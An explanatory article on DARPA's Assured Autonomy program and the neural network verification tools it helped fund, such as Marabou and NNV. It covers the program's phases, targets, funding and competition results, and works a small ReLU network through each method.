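# DARPA's Assured Autonomy Program and US Defense Funding of Neural Network Verification Tools

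## The program: its purpose, structure and targets

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays universities, companies and laboratories to do high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced the program in August 2017 and planned for it to run into 2022. It funded research on the safety of air, ground and underwater vehicles that steer themselves with the help of neural networks. Sandeep Neema, a program manager in DARPA's Information Innovation Office, led the program in its first years. The program and research offices of the Air Force and the Navy paid for much of the early work on Marabou, NNV and Verisig, software tools that check neural networks mathematically.

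A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls physical processes, such as a drone or a car. A learning-enabled component is a part of such a system whose behavior comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, such as one that takes in a camera image and outputs the position of the road's edge. *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA's web page for the program, gives the goal as "continual assurance" of systems that contain such components. DARPA meant that engineers would provisionally assure a system's safety and correct function at design time, and that they or their software would then monitor and update that assurance as the system operates and its surroundings change.

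Work of this kind produces three types of result that are easy to confuse. A mathematical proof establishes that a network, or a model of a vehicle that contains one, has some property for every input in a stated set. A monitor detects misbehavior while a network is running and does not require a proof that the network behaves correctly. A demonstration shows that a vehicle completed certain runs under certain conditions. A vehicle can do well in a demonstration even if nothing has been proved about its network, and a proof does not rule out a crash, since the engineers may have proved the wrong property or left something out of the model.

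### Why testing alone was not enough

Engineers have traditionally shown a vehicle to be safe by designing it under strict standards and then testing it. When DARPA (2017) announced the program, Neema objected that these standards were written for systems that have a human in the loop and do not change once they enter service. Developers of self-driving cars had adopted another approach, called "equivalent levels of safety", in which they compare the automated vehicle's accident rate in physical trials with that of human drivers.

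This comparison is difficult because serious accidents are rare. If human drivers have a certain kind of accident once every N miles, a vehicle exactly as safe still has about a 5 percent chance of covering 3N miles without one. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe, a tester therefore needs roughly 3N miles with no such accident. If the human rate is one in 100 million miles, that means 300 million miles. Showing that the vehicle is modestly safer takes far more, because the tester then has to tell two very small rates apart.

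In *Assured Autonomy*, the slides he showed to prospective contractors the day before the announcement, Neema (2017) cited an estimate from the research institute RAND of the test driving needed to show that a self-driving car is safe. RAND's 2016 report *Driving to Safety* put it at 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. That is 22 million miles a year, about what a hundred cars would cover driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A military service would presumably find such testing harder than a car maker, because it owns few copies of any experimental vehicle. Retraining adds to the difficulty, because a network with new weights is strictly a new system, and the miles its predecessor drove are at best indirect evidence about it.

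The Pentagon's 2015 strategy for testing autonomous systems, which Neema also quoted, called the standard practice of covering all states and all ranges of inputs an "unachievable goal" because a system can meet so many situations. Even a gray image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take more than 10^240 values. A 2015 Pentagon briefing in the archive of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) calls this problem "state-space explosion" and lists it with unpredictable environments, emergent behavior and communication between human and machine.

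Neema also cited the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technical matters. In its June 2016 report on autonomy, the board thought the department would not adopt autonomous systems without trust in both their performance and the absence of what it called "high-regret, unintended consequences". In another passage, which appears in Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017), the board asked for trustworthiness at design time and for ways to detect and respond to changes in trustworthiness at run time. DARPA built the program around these two requirements.

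DARPA accepted that simulation, which can cover a billion miles of driving overnight, reduces the number of physical trials, but held that it gives very little confidence about unlikely events with severe consequences. This seems right, because a simulator contains the hazards its builders thought of, at the frequencies they assigned, and rare accidents tend to have other causes. But Neema cited only reasons not to rely on tests. DARPA was betting that mathematics could do better for a vehicle with a neural network inside, and in 2017 there was little evidence that it could.

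One of Neema's slides compares two braking systems to show the limits of existing assurance methods. In a manual brake-by-wire system, a sensor reads the pedal and software passes the command to the brakes. Engineers can model every part of this system and assure its safety. An automatic system that brakes to avoid a collision adds a camera, a trained network that interprets the picture, and a controller that learns the car's dynamics during operation. Neema wrote that no one could assure the safety of this second system.

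### Proof, monitoring and argument

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Unlike testing, which checks one input at a time, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. But the proof applies only to the model, so a car can be unsafe despite a correct proof if its real brakes are weaker than the modeled ones.

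A very small network is enough to show what is at stake. Let the input x lie anywhere in [-1, 1], and let the network compute

h1 = ReLU(x + 0.5)

h2 = ReLU(x)

y = h1 - h2

where ReLU is the function max(0, x), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. It is the commonest nonlinear step in the networks that the program's tools analyzed. The true range of the output y is [0, 0.5]. Simple interval bounds, a method that carries only a lowest and a highest value through each step, give a maximum of 1.5.

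Suppose that safety requires y never to exceed 1. The requirement holds by a comfortable margin, but a verifier that has only the interval bound cannot confirm it and has to return "unknown". Such a verifier is sound, because it never declares a property proved when the property is false of the model. It is not complete, because a complete method always settles whether the property holds, given enough time. A verifier must be sound to be worth trusting, while completeness is useful but less essential and usually takes a lot of computing time. Some of the program's tools offered both. Imperial College London's project page, *Assured Autonomy*, describes the group's tool Venus as sound and complete for feed-forward ReLU networks, in which signals run from input to output without looping back.

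A system's reachable set is the set of all outputs or states it can arrive at from a given set of starting points. For the small network above, that is [0, 0.5]. Interval bounds give an over-approximation, a set that is easier to compute and certain to contain the true reachable set. If the over-approximation contains no dangerous output or state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the system may still be safe, because the true reachable set may not include it.

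Verifying a neural network alone establishes little about how a vehicle will behave, because the network's output steers the vehicle and the vehicle's new position changes the network's next input. Closed-loop verification therefore analyzes the network and vehicle together over many control steps. The slack in the computed sets matters far more here, because each step starts from the enlarged set left by the previous one, and the enlargement can compound until the result is useless. When engineers cannot prove that a system meets its requirement, they can use falsification, which searches in simulation for conditions that make the system violate it. Finding such conditions reveals a real flaw in the simulated system, but failing to find them does not prove that the system meets its requirement.

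Run-time assurance is designed on the assumption that the network may fail. Monitors watch the untrusted component and hand control to a trusted backup when safety is threatened. Participants in a workshop saw it as something to turn to when no one can verify that an autonomous system is safe enough (Computing Research Association, 2020). In *Assured Learning*, Galois, a contractor that specializes in software verification, proposed to write monitors in CoPilot, a language it had created with NASA. The monitors would check whether the assumptions behind the design-time analysis still held. When an assumption failed, the software would reassess the level of assurance and then either inform the user or change the vehicle's behavior.

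An assurance case brings all this together in a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. The top claim might be that a truck does not hit obstacles. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the perception network detects any object above a certain size in daylight and that the brakes stop the truck within a certain distance. Each narrower claim would rest on a proof, a simulation campaign or a test record. Because the perception claim covers only daylight, its evidence no longer applies at dusk, and the top claim loses one of its supports even though the truck has not changed.

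### Four technical areas

Neema's slides label this kind of evidence "conditional evidence" and give it its own symbol, because it counts only while certain conditions hold. This idea explains the program's structure. DARPA divided the work into four technical areas.

The first, Design for Assurance, covered what engineers do before a vehicle moves. Contractors were to develop formal verification that scales to whole systems, simulations that provoke unanticipated behavior, and ways to maximize test coverage. They were also to generate monitors automatically from the design, so that onboard software could check the conditions on which a proof depended.

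The second area, Assurance Monitoring and Control, covered the system during operation. DARPA wanted some monitors to enforce hard safety constraints and others to detect a shift in the data, which occurs when the vehicle meets conditions unlike those in which its network trained. The area also included safety-aware learning. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017), DARPA sought to build safety constraints into the learning process so that a network would respect them while still learning its task.

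The third area, Dynamic Assurance, was perhaps the most ambitious. An ordinary assurance case is a document that engineers finish before a system enters service. DARPA wanted an assurance case with a formal meaning, which a computer on the vehicle could re-evaluate as conditions changed. The contractors in this area were to lead the work of combining everyone else's evidence into a single argument, and help deploy it on the vehicle.

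The fourth area, Integration and Experimentation Platforms, was made up of the owners of the testbeds, the vehicles and simulators on which the program's tools would run. They supplied unclassified models, simulators and challenge problems, and were to validate the other contractors' assurance claims by experiment. DARPA barred any organization that won a contract in this area from working in the other three, as a prime contractor or a subcontractor. The rule formally kept tool developers from evaluating their own work, but the testbed owners also had a stake in a successful demonstration.

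To show prospective bidders how the program's parts might fit together, Neema described a hypothetical program built around an autonomous surface ship. In Phase 1, the ship would learn to recognize other vessels, and contractors would build an assurance case that it complied with COLREGS, the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. In Phase 2, it would learn how to pursue an evading vessel, and in Phase 3, it would learn how that vessel and its own hull move. The only physical demonstration would come in Phase 3, on a surrogate vessel. The real program dropped the ship scenario and used physical vehicles in experiments as early as Phase 1.

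### Phases, performers and testbeds

DARPA planned the program in three phases. The first was 18 months of research and building prototype tools, and the second was 15 months of making the methods scale. The third, also 15 months, was for maturing the tools, integrating them and showing them in a final demonstration. Neema expected the program to have two testbeds, enough to show that the tools did not depend on one kind of vehicle, and asked tool developers to plan to apply their work to both.

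In an interview on May 21, early in the program, he told Inside Defense that the testbeds would come from Boeing, which had a modified Cessna among its assets, and Northrop Grumman. By the end of Phase 1 there was a third owner. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center alongside the two companies, and names the following teams of performers, DARPA's word for organizations under contract to do a program's research:

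| Testbed owner | Vehicle | Performers working with it |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | A small aircraft, taxiing on the ground | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT Inc. |
| Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle | HRL Laboratories |
| Northrop Grumman | An autonomous undersea vehicle | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania |

The list covers only the collaborations that DARPA chose to highlight in January 2020. Imperial College London also worked under the program, on verifying single networks and on systems in which several learning-enabled components interact. Galois partnered with Purdue, the University of Texas at Austin, Oregon State and Rice. In *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*, the research institute SRI credits the program with TrinityAI, SRI's software for making learned models more trustworthy, resilient to attack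 and interpretable.

These groups used different methods. Imperial worked on exact verification, whereas Galois combined provably correct training with test generation and run-time monitors. Berkeley's toolkit, VerifAI, analyzes a system against formal models and specifications while allowing for uncertainty in its environment. Vanderbilt built a toolchain, ALC, that covers a component from data collection and training to verification. The program is better understood as a set of loosely connected research projects than as an effort to build one product, although its slides suggested a single dynamic assurance case.

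### The targets

Neema's briefing contains a table of objectives, one row for each technical area:

| Measure | State of the art in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of design-time verification | 10 or more dimensions, no learning-enabled components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 components |
| Monitoring overhead | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
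| Size of dynamic assurance case | Not applicable | 10 items of conditional evidence | 100 items | 1,000 items |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 of baseline | 0.01 of baseline | 0.001 of baseline |

DARPA said these figures were for "illustration purposes". They were not contractual thresholds, and the same slide asked proposers to devise quantitative measures for their own approach.

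A dimension here is one of the variables that describe the system's state. A car on flat ground needs at least four: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. If each variable can take only ten values, 20 dimensions give 10^20 possible states and 100 dimensions give 10^100. Verification tools avoid listing states one by one, but their task still tends to get much harder as dimensions are added, so the step from 20 to 100 was much more than a fivefold increase in difficulty. In the table, the complexity of the learning-enabled components also rises from low to high over the same period.

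DARPA wanted to bring monitoring overhead, the extra load that the monitors place on the vehicle's resources, below 10 percent of normal use. A small drone with little spare computing power could hardly run a monitor with a large overhead. The target for the assurance case is harder to interpret because Neema's slides do not define an item of conditional evidence, and a thousand trivial items could be less useful than ten good ones.

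Meeting the target in the last row would have justified the program's cost. Taken literally, it means that a system that once needed 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials would need only 10 to 100. This baseline does not quite match the announcement DARPA published a day later, in which the agency referred to "millions of physical trials". The two figures may count different things, but the gap shows how rough the baseline was. The table also does not specify how much confidence the smaller number of trials should provide, so no one could check whether a contractor had met the target.

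### Dates, money and results

Accounts of the program often date it from 2017, the year it was announced, to 2021. DARPA (2017) posted a notice on July 17 inviting interested organizations to a briefing on August 15, and the public announcement followed on August 16. The contract database HigherGov (2017) dates the formal solicitation, number HR001117S0045, to August 18, with proposals due on October 19. Neema's schedule had the research start in May 2018, so its three phases, 48 months in all, would end in April 2022.

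Performers' records are consistent with the later date. Imperial College London lists its project as running from 2018 to 2022, and DARPA reported in January 2020 that the first 18-month phase had recently concluded, which fits a start in spring 2018. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) posted *Assured Autonomy* (2022) on May 9, 2022. It still describes the program in the present tense and names William Martin as project lead, but this is weak evidence of activity because most of the wording comes from DARPA's older program page. The planned dates are firm, but it is unclear exactly when the last contract ended.

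DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), part of the yearly budget request to Congress, gives the clearest public account of the program's funding. It lists $15.7 million for Assured Autonomy in fiscal year 2018, $17.5 million in 2019, and a request for $25.6 million in 2020. DARPA attributed the increase to faster development and to testing on several vehicles. The program was about the same size as Explainable Artificial Intelligence, a better-known program in the same budget line, for which DARPA requested $26.1 million in 2020.

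The three annual figures for Assured Autonomy add up to $58.8 million. The last fiscal year they cover ended in September, 19 months before the program's planned finish, and the figure for that year is a request rather than a record of spending. The final cost was probably well above $58.8 million, but a reliable total would require the entries for 2021 and 2022. SRI gives its own share of the money as 2.02 million, presumably in dollars.

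No final score against the targets appears to have been published. DARPA's account of Phase 1 describes what the teams achieved on each vehicle but does not give the number of dimensions they verified, the overhead of their monitors or the reduction in trials. Neema said at the time that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment, and he named scalability and better coverage of hazards among the aims of Phase 2. The abstract of a later DARPA presentation, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, lists a toolbox, workshops, publications and a competition for verification tools, but no scores. Individual contractors may have reported figures to DARPA on the measures they had proposed for themselves, but there is no public evidence that any of them verified a system of 100 dimensions or cut the physical trials for a vehicle to a thousandth.

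## Marabou: proving properties by solving constraints

Marabou is a program that answers yes-or-no questions about neural networks. According to its entry on the Assured Autonomy tools portal, a question consists of a network and a property to check. Marabou turns these into constraints, which are equations and inequalities that must all hold at once, and searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the constraints but breaks the property. If there is none, Marabou has proved the property for every input in the stated range.

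### From Reluplex to Marabou 2.0

The method began with Reluplex, a tool that Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer wrote at Stanford University. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex handled networks with 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges a grant from Intel and no other funding. The paper appeared in February 2017, six months before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, so the basic idea did not come from the program.

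Marabou followed in 2019. The five Reluplex authors and eight others developed it at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), the original version was a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex and had limited ability to reason about a network as a whole. The 2024 version has seventeen authors at six institutions: Stanford, the Hebrew University, the company NRI Secure, Heriot-Watt, Strathclyde and East China Normal University. *Marabou 2.0* acknowledges science funders in the United States, Israel, Britain, the European Union and China, as well as Ford and two Stanford centers, but not DARPA. DARPA is connected to the version in between, which is on the program's tools portal.

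Marabou improved over these years. Wu and colleagues ran version 2.0 and an early version on 745 problems, with one processor core and an hour for each. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263, and median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. Early Marabou accepted only ReLU and maximum functions, whereas version 2.0 accepts more than ten kinds of nonlinear function. Researchers have used Marabou to find infinite loops in a robot's navigation, to check whether users can cheat a job scheduler, and to analyze a collision-avoidance network that Boeing flew.

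### One question, step by step

The small network from the previous section illustrates the method. Its input x lies in [-1, 1], and its output is y = h1 - h2, where h1 = ReLU(x + 0.5) and h2 = ReLU(x).

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y always stays below 0.6. The solver adds the negation of this property, y ≥ 0.6, as a constraint and looks for an input that satisfies it.

Next, the solver writes the network as constraints. The sum x + 0.5 and the difference h1 - h2 are linear, meaning they only add variables and multiply them by fixed numbers. Linear programming, a standard technique with very efficient solvers, can find the largest value of a variable under any number of linear constraints. But it cannot represent the two ReLUs, because each one consists of two straight pieces joined at a bend.

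The third step is to relax each ReLU, which means replacing it with looser constraints that are linear. The quantity x + 0.5 lies between -0.5 and 1.5. Over that range, the graph of the ReLU fits inside a triangle:

h1 ≥ 0

h1 ≥ x + 0.5

h1 ≤ 0.75(x + 1)

For h2, the constraints are h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x and h2 ≤ 0.5(x + 1). The triangles contain every combination of values the real network can produce, and some it cannot.

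The solver can now run the linear program. It finds that y can be as large as 0.75, at x = 0, where the triangle allows h1 = 0.75 and h2 = 0. The real network gives h1 = 0.5 there, so this is not a genuine counterexample. But the relaxation has not ruled out 0.6 either, and the solver cannot decide. (If the question had been whether y can reach 0.8, the answer would already be no.)

So the solver splits h1 into its two cases. In the active case, x + 0.5 is at least zero and h1 equals x + 0.5. Since h2 is never less than x, y is at most 0.5. In the inactive case, x + 0.5 is at most zero and h1 is zero. Since h2 is never negative, y is at most 0. The two cases cover every input, so the engineer has a proof that y never reaches 0.6.

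The solver never had to split h2. In a larger network, it would keep splitting any case that remained undecided. Once it has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, the remaining problem is linear, so the linear program gives an exact answer. The method is therefore complete as well as sound, at least in theory.

The actual tools organize the search differently. Reluplex gives each ReLU separate input and output variables instead of drawing triangles. It allows their values to violate the ReLU temporarily, then repairs the violations one at a time. On the example, it might start with x = 0 and raise h1 to 0.6 so that y reaches 0.6. But h1 should be 0.5 when x = 0, so it raises x to 0.1. Now h2 has to be 0.1, which lowers y to 0.5, and h1 has to rise to 0.7. Each round raises x by 0.1 and leaves the same gap. Katz and colleagues therefore had Reluplex split a ReLU after five repairs, a number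 they found by experiment.

By default, Marabou 2.0 uses a newer procedure called DeepSoI. It adds up how much a candidate solution violates each ReLU and tries to bring that total to zero within the relaxed constraints. A total of zero means the candidate is a genuine counterexample. If the search stalls, Marabou splits the ReLU it estimates to affect the total most. It also recomputes the bounds on the neurons in each new case, which often determines whether other ReLUs are active or inactive without splitting them. In the example's inactive case, x is at most -0.5, so h2 must be inactive too.

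### Why the number of cases can explode

Each split turns one problem into two, so a network with n undecided ReLUs can require up to 2^n cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90. No computer could check that many, so the method is practical only when the solver can discard most cases early.

On the networks that Katz and colleagues tested, splitting about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to settle all the others. A narrow input range helps a great deal because it leaves fewer ReLUs undecided. In one test, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that a network's advice does not change when each input moves by up to 0.01. For changes of up to 0.1 around the same point, it took four hours.

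There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is easy to check, by running the network on it and looking at the output, but that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

They showed this second part by turning a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute such a condition:

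1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - c)

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A network can compute all n conditions this way and add up the results. The sum can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Nobody has found a method that can, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

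The published proof has a small error, but the theorem stands. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the proof adds a piece of network to force them close to 0 or 1. As printed, that piece also allows 0.5. Using the expression x - ReLU(2x - 1) instead fixes the error, because between 0 and 1 it equals zero only at the two ends.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. A large network can be easier than a small one if its bounds show whether most of its ReLUs are active or inactive. But if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no complete verifier can be guaranteed to be fast on every network. An engineer who submits a new network cannot know in advance whether the answer will take a second or a month.

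### The ACAS Xu networks

The test case for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system looks up its advice in a table that takes more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft electronics, so researchers had trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype of these networks.

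Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to the networks: the distance and direction to the intruder (the other aircraft), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically. The designers limited each of these two to a few fixed values and trained one network for each combination, 45 in all. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and about 13,000 trained parameters.

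The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues objected that no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the tested points. They instead proved, for example, that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. This proof covers one network and a stated region of inputs.

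They checked ten such properties. The table lists most of them, with the total computing time for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property, in words | Networks | Result | Time in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
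| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved | 11 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The answers took about ten days of computing in total, not counting attempts that timed out. Reluplex still outperformed other solvers on eight easier questions with a four-hour limit. It answered all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi answered three and the general-purpose solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none.

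Of the two false properties, the one in the last row exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other property was false for 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue to advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. In this case the fault was in the property, which an engineer had to write by hand.

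None of these proofs shows that two aircraft will avoid colliding, because each covers only one piece of advice at one moment. Other groups later attempted closed-loop verification with the same networks.

### Rounding errors and proof certificates

The mathematical procedure behind Reluplex is sound, but rounding errors meant the program could give wrong answers. Computers normally round numbers to about sixteen digits, and the errors can accumulate over the millions of operations Reluplex may perform. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues instead measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it grew too large. They acknowledged that this increased confidence in the answer but did not guarantee it was correct.

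Marabou 2.0 deals with this problem by optionally writing a proof certificate that a separate, much simpler program can check. For each case in the search, the certificate records how to combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction. The small example has two cases. In the active case, h1 = x + 0.5 and h2 ≥ x give y ≤ 0.5, which contradicts y ≥ 0.6. In the inactive case, h1 = 0 and h2 ≥ 0 give y ≤ 0, which also contradicts y ≥ 0.6. The checker only has to do these sums and confirm that the two cases cover every possibility.

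Wu and colleagues report certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems, with little extra computing time. Some of the properties are false for some of the networks, so certifying all 180 was impossible. The certificates contained more than 1.46 million separate cases. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99 percent of them, and a trusted general-purpose solver confirmed the rest. Certificates seem to matter more than speed if a proof is to support a safety claim, because an auditor then has to trust only the checker. As of 2024, however, certificates did not work with some of Marabou's features, including its parallel mode, and a formally verified checker was still in development.

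### Where the tools stand now

Since 2020, developers have compared their tools every year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which grew out of a 2019 workshop. The organizers run every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the scoring rules:

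- A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points.
- A wrong answer costs 150 points.
- Running out of time, crashing or answering "unknown" earns nothing.

Tools earn no extra points for speed as long as they finish within the time limit. The organizers group related instances into benchmarks and rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks.

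With this penalty, one wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones. But the competition can penalize a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) name mandatory proofs, which would close this gap, as a longer-term goal in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

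Marabou came second overall in 2023 and first among tools that do not use graphics processors. It did not enter in 2025 or 2026, although Haoze Wu, first author of *Marabou 2.0*, helped organize the competition in both years. A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops the leading tool, α,β-CROWN. Vanderbilt University's NNV, which computes sets of possible outputs, has finished in the middle of the field.

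| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | Instances solved in 2025 | Place in 2025 (7 tools) | Place in 2026 (13 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1 | 1 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 5 | 5 |
| Marabou | Did not enter | – | – | – |

The 2025 figures cover the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks. In 2026, that track grew to 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. It still includes ACAS Xu, with all 45 networks and 186 instances. The time limits for those 186 instances add up to six hours, an average of just under two minutes each. In 2017, Reluplex needed more than two and a half hours per network for the first property in the table above. Faster hardware accounts for only part of the difference.

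The original networks are also among the smallest in the competition. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many. The VGGNet-16 properties concern small changes to particular images, sometimes to a single pixel, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of the airspace. Results on VGGNet-16 therefore don't show that the tools can verify networks of that size in general.

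Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on one approach. They split cases much as Marabou does, but instead of solving a linear program for each case, they pass straight-line bounds through the network. Graphics processors can do this for many cases at once. In the small example, such a tool would use the upper line h1 ≤ 0.75(x + 1) and a lower line h2 ≥ ax, with a slope a between 0 and 1. The bound on y is 1.5 when a = 0 and 1 when a = 1. When a = 0.75, the bound is 0.75, the same as the linear program found. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to the search for good slopes, and the β refers to a way of including the splits in the bounds.

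Small differences in rank deserve little weight. In 2025, the organizers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the machines round differently. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, NNV's score fell to 697.3 and its rank to sixth. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, under which a counterexample that works only within a tolerance still earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

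A new tool, vibecheck, took second place in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. This suggests that building a competitive verifier now takes much less work than before. It probably also makes independent proof checking more important, since people may know less about the code they are asked to trust.

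Defense agencies still fund some of this work. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge support from the Air Force and from a newer DARPA program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. The French institute CEA-List and the software company MathWorks paid for the 2025 competition's computing. MathWorks has also added the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, to its commercial software. Since the first release of 2026, its documentation has included *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example of checking the same networks that Reluplex took days to verify.

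## NNV: computing every output a network can produce

NNV, short for Neural Network Verification, computes a network's reachable set, which is every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs. An engineer can then check that set against any number of requirements, whereas Marabou checks one property at a time by searching for an input that violates it. Researchers at Vanderbilt University lead NNV's development, and the university's *NNV Design Studio*, the tool's entry on the Assured Autonomy portal, credits the program with part of the funding. Reachable sets are particularly useful for vehicles, because an engineer who knows every command a network can issue can work out everywhere the vehicle can go next.

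### Star sets

A reachable set usually contains infinitely many points, so NNV needs a compact way to describe one. It mainly uses star sets. A star set has a center c, basis vectors v1 to vm, and linear constraints on the coefficients t1 to tm. It contains every point

x = c + t1 v1 + t2 v2 + ... + tm vm

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. For example, a square with corners at (±1, ±1) has center (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and constraints that keep both coefficients between -1 and 1. The extra constraint t1 + t2 ≤ 1 cuts off one of its corners.

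Most of the computation in a network layer is affine, meaning the layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights W and adds a constant b. To apply this step to a whole star, NNV replaces c with Wc + b and each basis vector v with Wv, and leaves the constraints unchanged. With m basis vectors, this takes about as much arithmetic as running m + 1 single inputs through the layer, but the result covers every point in the star.

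It also takes little computation to keep only the part of a star on one side of a flat boundary, for example the points whose first coordinate is at least zero. That coordinate is a linear expression in the coefficients, so the cut only adds one constraint.

An earlier version of the method used polyhedra, described by their faces or their corners. Converting between the two descriptions can take a great deal of computation. For example, a cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces but more than a million corners. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, name these conversions and the computation needed for affine steps as the main obstacles to the polyhedron method. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), exact analysis of the ACAS Xu networks was on average more than 70 times faster with stars than with polyhedra.

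### The example network, layer by layer

In the small network from the earlier sections, the input x lies in [-1, 1], so the starting star has center 0, basis vector 1 and a single coefficient t between -1 and 1. The first layer computes the pair (x + 0.5, x), which turns the star into

(0.5, 0) + t (1, 1), with -1 ≤ t ≤ 1

This is a line segment from (-0.5, -1) to (1.5, 1).

The exact method then applies the ReLUs one at a time. If a coordinate is positive throughout the star, NNV leaves it alone, and if it is negative throughout, NNV sets it to zero. If it changes sign, NNV cuts the star in two at zero and treats each part separately. Here x + 0.5 changes sign at x = -0.5 and x changes sign at 0, which produces three stars:

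| Inputs x | h1 | h2 | y = h1 - h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [-1, -0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [-0.5, 0] | x + 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| [0, 1] | x + 0.5 | x | 0.5 |

Their union gives y in [0, 0.5], which is the true range. Two ReLUs could have produced four stars, but h2 cannot be active while h1 is inactive.

Because every star keeps its original coefficient, NNV can also trace outputs back to inputs. If y had to stay below 0.4, NNV would find that exactly the inputs from -0.1 to 1 violate the requirement. Marabou would stop at the first such input it found.

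The approximate method never splits a star. For each ReLU whose input changes sign, it adds a new coefficient for the output and confines it to the same triangle that Marabou uses. The resulting star therefore gives y a range of [-0.25, 0.75]. The upper limit matches that of Marabou's relaxation, and the lower limit occurs at x = -0.5, where the triangles allow h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.25.

NNV can also use zonotopes, which are stars whose coefficients vary independently, each within a fixed interval. A zonotope cannot represent the triangle, so the usual method encloses each ReLU in a larger parallelogram.

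| Method | Computed range of y |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | [-1, 1.5] |
| Zonotope | [-0.375, 1] |
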